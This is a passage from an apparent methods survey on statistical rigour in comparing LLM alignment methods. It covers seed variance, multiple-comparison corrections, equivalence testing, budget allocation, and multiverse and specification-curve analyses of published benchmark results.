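At 90% power ($z_\beta = 1.28$), detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they could run.

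Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on preference training in *CaveBench*. In their benchmark, a model is given pictures from inside a simulated apparatus and must identify which hidden controls were used at each of one to six events. An answer counts only if every event is right. They applied SFT to Qwen3.5-9B, then trained it further with KTO or SimPO, using two seeds for each.

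| Method and run | Four events | Five events | Six events | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, first seed | 35.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 47.8 |
| KTO, second seed | 41.5 | 19.0 | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| SimPO, first seed | 57.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 57.2 |
| SimPO, second seed | 55.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 57.2 |

KTO's two runs differ by 6.5 points at four events, or 13 of 200 questions, and agree exactly at six. Two runs give a very poor estimate of the variation between runs, and their scores can easily match by coincidence, so someone who looked only at the six-event scores could wrongly conclude that the seed makes no difference. SimPO's runs have the same overall score but differ slightly at five of the six lengths.

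Variation between runs does not explain SimPO's lead over KTO at four or more events, since SimPO's worse run beats KTO's better one by at least 12 points each time. It could explain SimPO's lead over DPO, which is only 0.7 points when averaged over all lengths (57.2% against 56.5%). Lin and colleagues list separate runs only for SimPO and KTO, so the lead over DPO can't be checked in the same way.

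### A gain that survived retraining

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, proposed GAPO, which gives less weight to preference pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. They developed it with seed 42, then trained GAPO and SimPO on Mistral-Instruct with three new seeds and the settings fixed. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

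| Seed | SimPO | GAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.44 | 33.89 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 30.88 | 34.34 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 33.01 | 35.30 | 2.29 |
| Mean of new seeds | 31.44 | 34.51 | 3.07 |
| 42 (development) | 32.10 | 35.70 | 3.60 |

GAPO's worst new run beat SimPO's best. With so few runs, a test should use Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. If both methods vary equally between seeds, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.6 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero.

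Reporting the development seed (42) separately was right, because settings chosen using one seed's scores can partly fit that seed's random variation. GAPO's score and gain were both higher on seed 42 than on any of the new seeds, which is consistent with such overfitting, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The paper's main results table uses the seed-42 figures, so its gain of 3.6 points is probably about half a point too high.

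All these runs used the same 805 prompts, so the three seeds provide little evidence about whether the gain would hold on other prompts. The other single-run results provide more. GAPO led SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for all four starting models and on Arena-Hard for three of them, trailing by 0.1 points on the fourth.

### Reporting the best seed

If a team trains a method with five seeds and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the method's true mean, by the same calculation as for the best of several hyperparameter trials. Cho and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for SimPO, so the best of five such runs would on average be about 1.6 points too high, which is more than half of GAPO's average gain. The best of five would also beat a single run of an equally good method five times out of six.

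Reporting the best of five runs for both methods doesn't fully solve the problem, because it favors the method whose scores vary more. GAPO's standard deviation was 0.7 points, half of SimPO's. Taking the best of five would raise SimPO's score by about 0.8 points more than GAPO's, so a real gain by GAPO over SimPO would look smaller.

Leaving out failed runs is a milder form of the same selection. The three Greek runs average 73.8, or 76.3 without the failed one. Dropping it could be reasonable, since users would notice a model that ignores the requested format and would train another. But researchers should decide in advance what counts as a failure, judge it on data other than the reported benchmark, and apply the same rule to every method. The paper should also state how many runs failed, because a method that fails one time in three takes more training runs to produce a usable model.

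The simplest safeguard is to choose the seeds before training and publish every score. Checking that the trained weights differ across seeds also helps, because software that ignores the seed setting can produce identical runs and a false standard deviation of zero.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive, on average, in one of every 20 comparisons where there is no real difference. If a paper makes 20 independent comparisons of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

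The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons and a 5% significance level, a result is significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) is below 0.01. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, even if the comparisons are related, but it misses many real gains.

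Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, and counts results as significant until one exceeds its threshold. Bonferroni is easier to apply to someone else's table but has no statistical advantage over Holm.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method makes a weaker promise. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$ and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. When the comparisons are independent, at most 5% of the accepted results are false on average. Suppose a new method is compared with five baselines:

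| Baseline | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the new method significantly beats four baselines. That number falls to three with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. None of these four results would support a claim that the method beats every baseline.

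Gkountouras and colleagues report 21 paired comparisons with 95% intervals and don't correct for multiple comparisons. Twelve intervals exclude zero. Chance alone would produce about one, so it can't explain the overall pattern, though it could explain some of the weaker results. If the errors are roughly normal, about eight of the twelve results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. CANON's 10.5-point gain over the untrained model on AMC would remain significant, but its 4.8-point gain over GRPO (interval 0.8 to 8.9) would not.

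The hardest part of correcting for multiple comparisons is deciding which comparisons to count. A paper with one main comparison, chosen in advance, needs no correction for that result, even if it also reports twenty secondary comparisons. But if the researchers tried six versions of their method on three benchmarks and reported only the best combination, they made 18 comparisons, and readers can't correct for the 17 they don't know about.

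### When a difference is not significant

A test with few training runs will often miss a real gain. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the smallest detectable gain is about 10 points. If two methods do not differ significantly in such an experiment, one could still easily be five points better.

Gkountouras and colleagues compared CANON with a much longer GRPO run that used correct answers and 16 times the compute. GRPO led by 3.1 points on AMC, with an interval from −0.3 to 6.9, and they note that this lead is not significant. But the interval also includes leads of more than six points, so the data don't show that CANON is as good.

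Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim that two methods are equally good. They first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a gain of $\delta$ or more and the other to reject a gain of $-\delta$ or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

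CANON compares its method with an "oracle" version that learns from verified correct solutions. On AMC the oracle led by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 3.4 and a 90% interval from roughly −2.0 to 2.8. The two versions are therefore equivalent with a margin of three points but not two. On GPQA-Diamond the oracle led by 7.9 points, with an interval from 4.7 to 11.2, so the versions are clearly not equivalent there by either margin.

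Researchers must choose the margin before seeing the data, since any two methods count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Narrower margins require more prompts. With the paired results from the earlier example, researchers would need about 4,900 prompts, six times as many as AlpacaEval has, for an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal models are within two points of each other.

### Splitting a budget between seeds and prompts

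Suppose researchers train each method $R$ times and test every run on the same $n$ prompts. The variance of the measured gain, which is its standard error squared, is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat G)^2 = \frac{2\sigma_T^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_W^2}{nR}$$

- $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between training runs, assumed equal for both methods.
- $\sigma_P$ is how much the true difference between the methods varies from prompt to prompt.
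- $\sigma_W$ is the random variation in a single answer and its verdict.

Adding training runs does not reduce the middle term, and the first term stays the same however many prompts are added. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces only the last term.

Suppose $\sigma_T$ is 1.4 points and the paired variance from the earlier example is split equally between $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_W$. Suppose also that a training run costs \$100, and that generating and judging 805 answers costs \$10.

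| Runs per method | Prompts | Total cost | Standard error | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | \$220 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 18,515 | \$660 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 805 | \$660 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5,232 | \$660 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

A single run per method is a poor use of \$660, because even an unlimited number of prompts could not reduce the standard error below 2.0 points. Three runs on the standard benchmark do better, and two runs on a larger set of prompts do better still. The last column assumes that the researchers already know $\sigma_T$. If they had to estimate it from two or three runs, they could detect only larger gains, which is a reason to do a third run.

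Few teams have 5,000 suitable prompts, so they should use every prompt in the benchmark and spend the rest of the budget on training runs. The best split also depends on how stable training is. If $\sigma_T$ were 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, one run per method would leave a standard error of at least 6.2 points, and almost all the budget should go to more runs. If it were 0.3, as for CANON on AMC, a second run would add little and more prompts would help more. Training the baseline a few times before the main experiment gives a rough estimate of $\sigma_T$.

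## Listing the defensible protocols and running them all

Changing one protocol choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) found such an effect in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, when they trained image classifiers with different learning rates and batch sizes. Test accuracy correlated only weakly with either setting alone (0.08 and −0.2) but stayed high as long as the two rose together. A multiverse analysis can catch such effects because it computes and reports the result under every defensible specification.

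### The procedure

Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in psychology. For a comparison of two alignment methods, the steps are:

1. State the claim, for example that people prefer SimPO's answers to DPO's when both methods have had equal tuning.
2. List the choices that the claim leaves open, and the options for each.
3. Rule out indefensible options and write down the reason for each.
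4. Remove combinations that are impossible or contradict themselves.
5. Freeze the list before seeing any results.
6. Run every remaining specification and report all the results.

Steegen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a published claim that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had surveyed 275 women and found a significant result ($p = 0.012$). Five of the choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile, had other reasonable options. Where possible, Steegen and colleagues took these options from the original team's own papers, which made it hard for that team to reject them as unreasonable.

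The options gave $5 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 180$ combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and a different one to predict the next period. Of the remaining 120 combinations, 7 gave a significant result. If fertility had no effect, chance would produce about 6.

In the original team's second study, 88 of 210 specifications were significant, and the result depended heavily on whether women who were dating one partner counted as single. Steegen and colleagues concluded that a clearer survey question would have removed this choice. Better measurement can also shrink an alignment multiverse. If a check against human verdicts shows that one of two judges is much less accurate, the evaluator can leave that judge out.

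Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, stops them from choosing a specification because of its result. But the result may still depend on which specification they chose, so preregistration does not replace a multiverse analysis.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposed using the method for training settings, and Bell and colleagues applied it to a dispute about SGD and Adam, two algorithms that update a model's weights. An earlier paper had reported that SGD was better, but two replications had eliminated SGD's lead by tuning an additional Adam setting. Bell and colleagues varied that setting and the learning rate. SGD performed better over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam performed better below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for almost all of the variation in the performance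 gap, and the additional setting for almost none. Each comparison used the same learning rate for both algorithms, so the results don't show which is better when each uses its own best rate.

### Which options belong in the same multiverse

In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that options belong in the same set only if there is good reason to consider them equivalent. The options should measure the same thing about equally well, estimate the same effect and have similar precision. The table applies this test to comparisons of alignment methods.

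| Relationship between the options | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Two judges that agree with people equally often on both methods' answers | Put them in one multiverse |
| One is plainly worse | A judge whose verdicts are close to random | Leave it out |
| They answer different questions | Win rates with and without length control | Run separate multiverses |
| Nobody knows which is better | Two judges that no one has checked against people | Report them separately, as exploratory |

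A noisy protocol can reverse a result by chance. MT-Bench has about a tenth as many prompts as AlpacaEval, so if scores on both varied equally from prompt to prompt, MT-Bench's standard error would be about three times as large.

Including specifications that aren't defensible can hide a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation increased depression, with a true standardized effect of 0.20. They then combined 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications, without asking which were sensible. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the effects were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. Half the specifications controlled for fatigue, which biased their estimates because both inflammation and depression caused fatigue in the simulation. When the researchers applied their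 own test of which specifications to include, they kept two separate sets of six, one for each plausible account of what causes fatigue.

The same thing could happen to a comparison of alignment methods. Suppose method A leads method B by 4 points with a good judge on a suitable benchmark, at each of three temperatures. An evaluator then adds three judges whose verdicts are almost random and a second benchmark on which both methods score about 95%. There are now 24 specifications, and only the original 3 can detect the gain. If each method leads in about half of the other 21, B will lead in roughly 10 specifications, and the results will look like chance despite the real gain.

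If the list of specifications is too narrow, a false gain can appear in all of them. Suppose people like two methods' answers equally, but a judge gives one method 4 extra points for phrases that method has learned to use. Three temperatures, two judge templates and two ways of counting ties give 12 specifications, and the favoured method could lead in all 12 because they share the same judge. Adding a second judge that doesn't reward those phrases would give 24 specifications, and the lead would disappear in the 12 that use the new judge. The number of specifications is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a test is, and a reader should first check whether the list varies the choice most likely to have produced the gain.

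Researchers disagree about how strict the test should be. Steegen and colleagues want every plausible option included, even if some seem better than others. Critics say this can exaggerate uncertainty. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites Auspurg's criticism of a political science multiverse made up mostly of inferior combinations. The strict test is hard to apply, though, because researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, as Short and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method. It also gives an evaluator who wants a particular result another way to influence it, by declaring inconvenient options inferior. To address this, Del Giudice and Gangestad say researchers must publish evidence or an argument for each decision, so that readers can challenge it.

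A reasonable compromise is to freeze a small main list and a larger exploratory one. Gringras (2026) did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety. The plan listed 29 open choices. The main analysis varied three of them, giving 18 specifications, and an exploratory analysis varied nine, giving 384.

### Five benchmarks and 612 scores

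*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applied the idea to three released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. It used about 295 questions from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test social bias, ToxiGen tests recognition of hate speech, and XSTest tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

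They varied four choices:

- **Prompt template:** four versions, one of which asks the model to reason step by step.
- **Decoding:** greedy, or sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7. Sampled scores are averages over five evaluation seeds.
- **Examples in the prompt:** none, three or five solved questions.
- **Scoring path:** free-form scoring, in which a program extracts the answer from the model's text, or log-probability scoring, which picks the option that the model considers most likely.

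Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so it works only with the greedy setting. CrowS-Pairs allows only the 12 log-probability specifications, while the other four benchmarks each allow those 12 and 36 free-form ones. Across three models, this makes $3 \times (4 \times 48 + 12) = 612$ scores.

Before computing the results, Li and colleagues recorded the protocol options and the measure of disagreement in a file where later changes could be detected. A smaller core set of options leaves out the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7, because neither is standard for these benchmarks.

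For models A and B, let $N_+$ be the number of specifications in which A scores higher, $N_-$ the number in which B does, and $|C|$ the total number, including ties. The reversal rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

$\rho$ is 0 if at least one of the two models never leads, and it cannot exceed 0.5. For the least stable pair of models on TruthfulQA, the model that led less often was ahead in 23 of 48 specifications, so $\rho = 23/48 \approx 0.479$.

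The table gives the highest reversal rate among the three pairs of models. The numbers in brackets show how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | All specifications | Core set | Free-form only | Log-probability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.407 (4) | 0.361 (4) | 0.000 (1) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.407 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
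| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.444 (4) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.333 (5) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | 0.000 (2) | – | 0.250 (3) |

An evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models on XSTest by choosing among these settings. One ranking occurs only at a temperature of 0.7, which the core set excludes, leaving five in that set.

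One scoring path measures what a model writes, and the other measures which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability. Because these are different quantities, the two paths belong in separate multiverses by Del Giudice and Gangestad's test. On TruthfulQA, all 12 log-probability specifications rank the models in the same order, and the free-form reversal rate is 0.361. The headline figure of 0.479 is higher partly because it mixes the two paths. On ToxiGen, separating the paths does not make the rankings more stable. The comparison between paths isn't perfectly controlled, because only the free-form specifications include sampling.

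Some software failures could also look like reversals. With the step-by-step template, the program found no answer in 12% of ToxiGen responses on average. When Li and colleagues kept only the specifications in which the program could read at least 95% of each model's answers, the TruthfulQA figure stayed at 0.479 and XSTest still produced all six rankings. An earlier version of their software cut the question off the end of long prompts. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed individual scores by as much as 51 points. Reading a few complete prompts and answers from every kind of specification before running a multiverse can help catch such faults.

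### The same settings in three software packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three widely used evaluation packages. They chose the same settings in each: greedy decoding, no examples in the prompt and 300 questions.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM-lite | Inspect AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| BBQ | – | 91.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 |

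The choice of questions could not plausibly explain these gaps, because the standard error of a difference between two such scores is at most about 4 points. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect AI shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM-lite joins the question to each answer and ranks the results. The packages also format prompts differently and may have drawn different questions. Li and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences.

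A team could therefore report a 20-point gain for a method that is only as good as the baseline if it tests the method in one package and copies the baseline's score from a paper that used another. The team should run both methods in the same package, even when the two papers list identical settings.

### What the reversal rate leaves out

The reversal rate doesn't measure the size of each lead. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge them under eight sets of instructions. GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.0 to 53.9, where 50 is a tie, under the four that let the judge reason first, and 49.4 to 49.9 under the four that asked for the verdict alone. The reversal rate is $4/8 = 0.5$, the highest possible, although GPT-4.1 mini never scored more than 0.6 points below a tie.

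Yorke ran every set of instructions at least twice, which shows how much of the variation is noise. Three runs of the standard instructions gave 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Asking for the verdict alone lowered the score by 3.7 points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 5.0, so the format probably had a real effect. But the scores just below 50 are too close to a tie to show that o3-mini was better under those instructions.

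Noise may also account for some of the reversals in SafetyRepro. With 295 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so two similar models could easily swap places. SafetyRepro tested this with three random subsets of the TruthfulQA questions under four specifications and found no reversals between subsets. But each subset contained 80% of the questions, so the subsets overlapped heavily, and the test is weak evidence of how the models would rank on new questions.

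Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in free-form scores came from the models and how much from the evaluation choices. The choices accounted for more than the models on three of four benchmarks (34.7% against 9.1% on BBQ, for example). This doesn't show that rankings are unstable, because a choice that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change any gain.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found that switching among twelve versions of a judge's prompt changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 points but left the rankings of six models mostly intact. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89, which means that about 95% of model pairs kept their order.

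A ranking can change only if a choice affects the models differently, which statisticians call an interaction. In SafetyRepro, interactions account for 41% to 54% of the variation, but that figure also includes interactions between two evaluation choices, such as template and decoding, which can leave every gain unchanged. With interactions this large, the variation can't be cleanly divided between models and protocol. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) explains that the usual way to find the most important choice, a regression that adds up a separate effect for each choice, misses interactions. A simpler check is to compare the gain in pairs of specifications that differ in only one choice.

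SafetyRepro compares released models from three companies, so it can't show how often evaluation choices would reverse the ranking of two alignment methods. Models trained with DPO and SimPO from the same starting model are more alike, and evaluation choices may affect their scores more equally. But the gaps between their scores are also smaller, so a smaller difference in those effects could reverse their ranking.

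The results may not hold for larger models either. Under four basic specifications, the spread of Qwen2.5's XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 points at 7B to 6.8 at 32B, while on TruthfulQA it grew from 49.4 to 63.1. Yi-1.5 followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues ran all the models with compressed 4-bit weights, but this probably mattered less than model size, because the three smaller models kept the same order with 16-bit weights in 17 of 18 matched comparisons.

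### What a multiverse costs

Each new choice multiplies the number of specifications. According to *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023), the median multiverse analysis in practice has thousands of them. The computation needed grows more slowly, because many specifications can share the same trained models, answers and verdicts. Changing the training data requires retraining and retesting, but changing the judge requires only new verdicts, and changing how ties count requires only a new calculation.

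Consider a multiverse for the claim that people prefer SimPO's answers to DPO's. Each method gets $K$ tuning trials and $R$ final training runs. Every final model answers the prompts under $D$ decoding settings. Each of $J$ judge setups then compares the two methods' answers directly, in both orders. The total cost is

$$\text{Cost} = 2K c_K + 2R c_T + 2RD c_G + RDJ c_J$$

Suppose that, with 805 prompts, training and scoring one tuning trial costs \$110 ($c_K$), one final training run costs \$100 ($c_T$), generating one set of answers costs \$2 ($c_G$) and judging one pair of answer sets costs \$16 ($c_J$). The table gives the costs for 12 tuning trials, three final runs, three decoding settings and four judge setups, plus an unchanged repeat of one setup to measure noise, as Yorke did.

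| Stage | Choices that require repeating it | Plan | Jobs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Training data, search range | 12 trials per method | 24 | \$2,640 |
| Final training | Training data, chosen settings | 3 seeds per method | 6 | \$600 |
| Generation | Temperature, length limit, chat template, system prompt | Greedy, 0.7 and 1.0 | 18 | \$36 |
| Judging | Judge, instructions, comparison model | 2 judges with 2 templates each | 36 | \$576 |
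| Repeat judging | None | 1 of the 4 setups again | 9 | \$144 |
| Calculation | Ties, length control, combining benchmarks | 2 rules for ties, with and without length control | – | \$0 |

The total cost is \$3,996, and tuning and training account for 81% of it. Without length control, there are $3 \times 4 \times 2 = 24$ specifications. The length-controlled results form a second multiverse of 24, because length control changes the question being tested. Training seeds don't add specifications, since there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. The gain in each specification is the average over the three pairs of training runs.

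A third judge, with both templates, would cost \$288 and add 12 specifications to each multiverse. A second preference dataset would add 24 specifications to each but cost another \$3,996, because settings that work well on one dataset can work poorly on another, so both methods would need new tuning. Mahadik and colleagues needed 70 DPO training runs to cover five model sizes on one dataset. A team with little money should therefore vary the judge and decoding thoroughly and limit its claim to the dataset it used.

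Evaluation alone can also take days of computing. Li and colleagues report an average of about 430 seconds per configuration. Their 612 scores took about three days if that average covers all five seeds of a sampled configuration, or about nine days if it covers a single seed.

When running the full list would take too much computing, *Multicurious* allows researchers to run a sample of it. A random sample of 100 specifications estimates the share that favour one method with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, however long the full list is. Bell and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next specifications to run. This can save more computing when the choices are numbers such as learning rates, but the final estimates then depend partly on the fitted model. For the design above, sampling would save little, because most of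 the computing happens before any answer is judged.

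## Drawing and testing a specification curve

A multiverse analysis can produce hundreds of gains, too many to read one by one. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) propose listing the reasonable specifications, plotting all their results in one graph in order of size, and testing whether the whole set could plausibly have come from data with no real effect.

The upper panel of the plot has one dot per specification, ordered from the smallest result to the largest. The lower panel has a row for every option, with a mark under each dot whose specification used that option. If the marks in a row cluster at one end, that option probably raises or lowers the result.

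In *Specification Curve*, an earlier version of the same work, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) applied the method to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five choices, such as which storms to leave out as extreme, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. In 1,704 specifications, feminine names were associated with more deaths, but only 37 of the results were significant. The lower panel showed that an estimate below zero required an unusual combination of choices. Because 1,728 dots would not fit, the plot showed the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest.

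### The published SimPO results as a curve

Meng and colleagues published results for four starting models on five measures, which give 20 values of SimPO's gain over DPO. Twelve of these are differences between win rates, in percentage points. The table arranges the twelve as a specification curve, with the gains in order at the top and the choices marked underneath.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
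|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain** | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Mistral-Base | | | | | | | | ● | ● | | ● | |
| Mistral-Instruct | | | | | ● | | ● | | | | | ● |
| Llama-3-Base | | | ● | | | ● | | | | ● | | |
| Llama-3-Instruct | ● | ● | | ● | | | | | | | | |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | | | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● | | | |
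| AlpacaEval 2, raw | | ● | | | | ● | | | | | ● | ● |
| Arena-Hard | ● | | | | ● | | | ● | | ● | | |

All twelve gains are positive, with a median of 5.05 points. Llama-3-Instruct has three of the four smallest, and the two Mistral models have six of the eight largest. The length-controlled gains stay near the middle, while the raw and Arena-Hard gains vary widely. The headline gain of 6.4 points is the fourth largest but not an outlier.

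This curve describes published results and is not a full multiverse analysis, because Meng and colleagues used only one judge and one decoding setting per starting model on each of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The starting model is also part of the training recipe, not the evaluation protocol, and raw and length-controlled win rates measure different things.

### What the MT-Bench zeros mean

The other eight gains are differences between MT-Bench ratings, which run from 1 to 10. Five are 0.0, two are 0.1 and one is 0.3. Adding them to the same curve would put all eight at the far left and make them look like the weakest evidence for SimPO, even though rating points and percentage points are different units. For the same reason, the median of all 20 gains, 3.2, has no unit.

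One way to compare results on different scales is to divide each result by a reference value on its own scale. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws curves for ten empirical papers, plotting each estimate as a ratio to the published one. The ten papers can then share an axis, but the method needs a published estimate in the same unit. *When AI Analysts Disagree* leaves out one family of outcomes because those outcomes have no stable published scale.

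For MT-Bench, a natural reference is the improvement from the SFT model to the DPO model, since it shows whether the benchmark can detect preference training at all. For the Instruct models, "SFT" means the released model that training started from.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO minus SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO minus DPO | MT-Bench, GPT-4: DPO minus SFT | MT-Bench, GPT-4: SimPO minus DPO |
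|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.7 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 9.7 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 12.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 14.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

DPO barely changed the two Instruct models' MT-Bench scores, although it raised their length-controlled win rates by 10 to 14 points. SimPO's gain of 0.0 over DPO on MT-Bench is almost no evidence either way for these models, because the benchmark's scale is too coarse or its sample too small.

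The zero for Mistral-Base is harder to dismiss as noise. SimPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was nearly as large as DPO's gain over SFT. If MT-Bench scores had risen in proportion, SimPO would have gained about another point. Suppose the difference between two models' ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points from question to question. With 80 questions, the 95% interval would be about 0.4 points either way, so a one-point gain should have been visible. The same proportional calculation for Llama-3-Base predicts a gain of only 0.35 points, which noise could hide.

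However, a judge's ratings may not rise in proportion to quality. They could rise steeply when a model stops making obvious mistakes and hardly at all when its good answers get better. The Mistral-Base result therefore suggests that MT-Bench ratings do not capture the kind of improvement SimPO makes, but it does not show that the improvement is unreal.

### How much each choice accounts for

The lower panel gives a visual impression of which choices matter. A variance decomposition puts numbers on it. For choice $k$, in a table where every combination of options appears once,

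$$\eta^2_k = \frac{\sum_c \big(\bar G_{k(c)} - \bar G\big)^2}{\sum_c \big(G(c) - \bar G\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar G$ is the average gain over all specifications, and $\bar G_{k(c)}$ is the average over those that use the same option for choice $k$ as specification $c$. The result is the share of the variation in gain associated with choice $k$ alone.

The starting model accounts for 51% of the variation in the twelve SimPO gains, and the measure accounts for 9%. The remaining 40% is interaction between the two or noise. Arena-Hard, for example, gives the largest of the three gains for Llama-3-Base and the smallest for Llama-3-Instruct. With only one result for each combination of model and measure, we can't tell whether this difference is a real interaction or chance.

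The scores Yorke obtained with eight sets of judging instructions show a much simpler pattern. The four sets that asked only for a verdict gave the four lowest scores, and the output format accounts for about 98% of the variation. The other two choices, which criteria the judge applied and whether it received a description of the task, account for about 1% each.

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied the method to language models that stand in for survey respondents. They crossed choices such as model, persona, question framing, temperature and number of examples, which gave 2,592 combinations across six models. They ran 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The expected difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans appeared on all three questions, in the same direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases.

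The choice that mattered most varied by question. On gun control, framing accounted for 16.0% of the variation and the model for 6.5%, a significant difference ($p = 0.008$). On the other two questions, the model mattered most. An evaluator who had studied only gun control would have focused on varying the framing and missed the model's greater importance elsewhere. Alignment benchmarks may have the same problem, since they mix many kinds of prompts.

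Variance shares are easy to misread because they depend on which options the researchers included and on how noisy the rest of the data is. Adding one extreme temperature, for example, would make temperature look more important. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) found that prompt wording had a share of about 0.87 for a GPT model and 0.40 for a Llama model. Llama's outputs varied four to seven times as much within each group, which would lower wording's share even if wording had the same absolute effect on both models. The researchers therefore withdrew their interpretation of the difference. A paper should report the size of each effect in points beside its share, and one that compares alignment methods should decompose the variance in the gain rather than in the scores.

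### Testing the whole curve

Specifications in a multiverse share prompts, trained models and often the same answers, so their results are correlated. If the sampled prompts happen to favour one method under one specification, they will usually favour it under the others too. Agreement among 24 specifications is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, in which case the probability of all 24 favouring the same method by chance would be about one in eight million.

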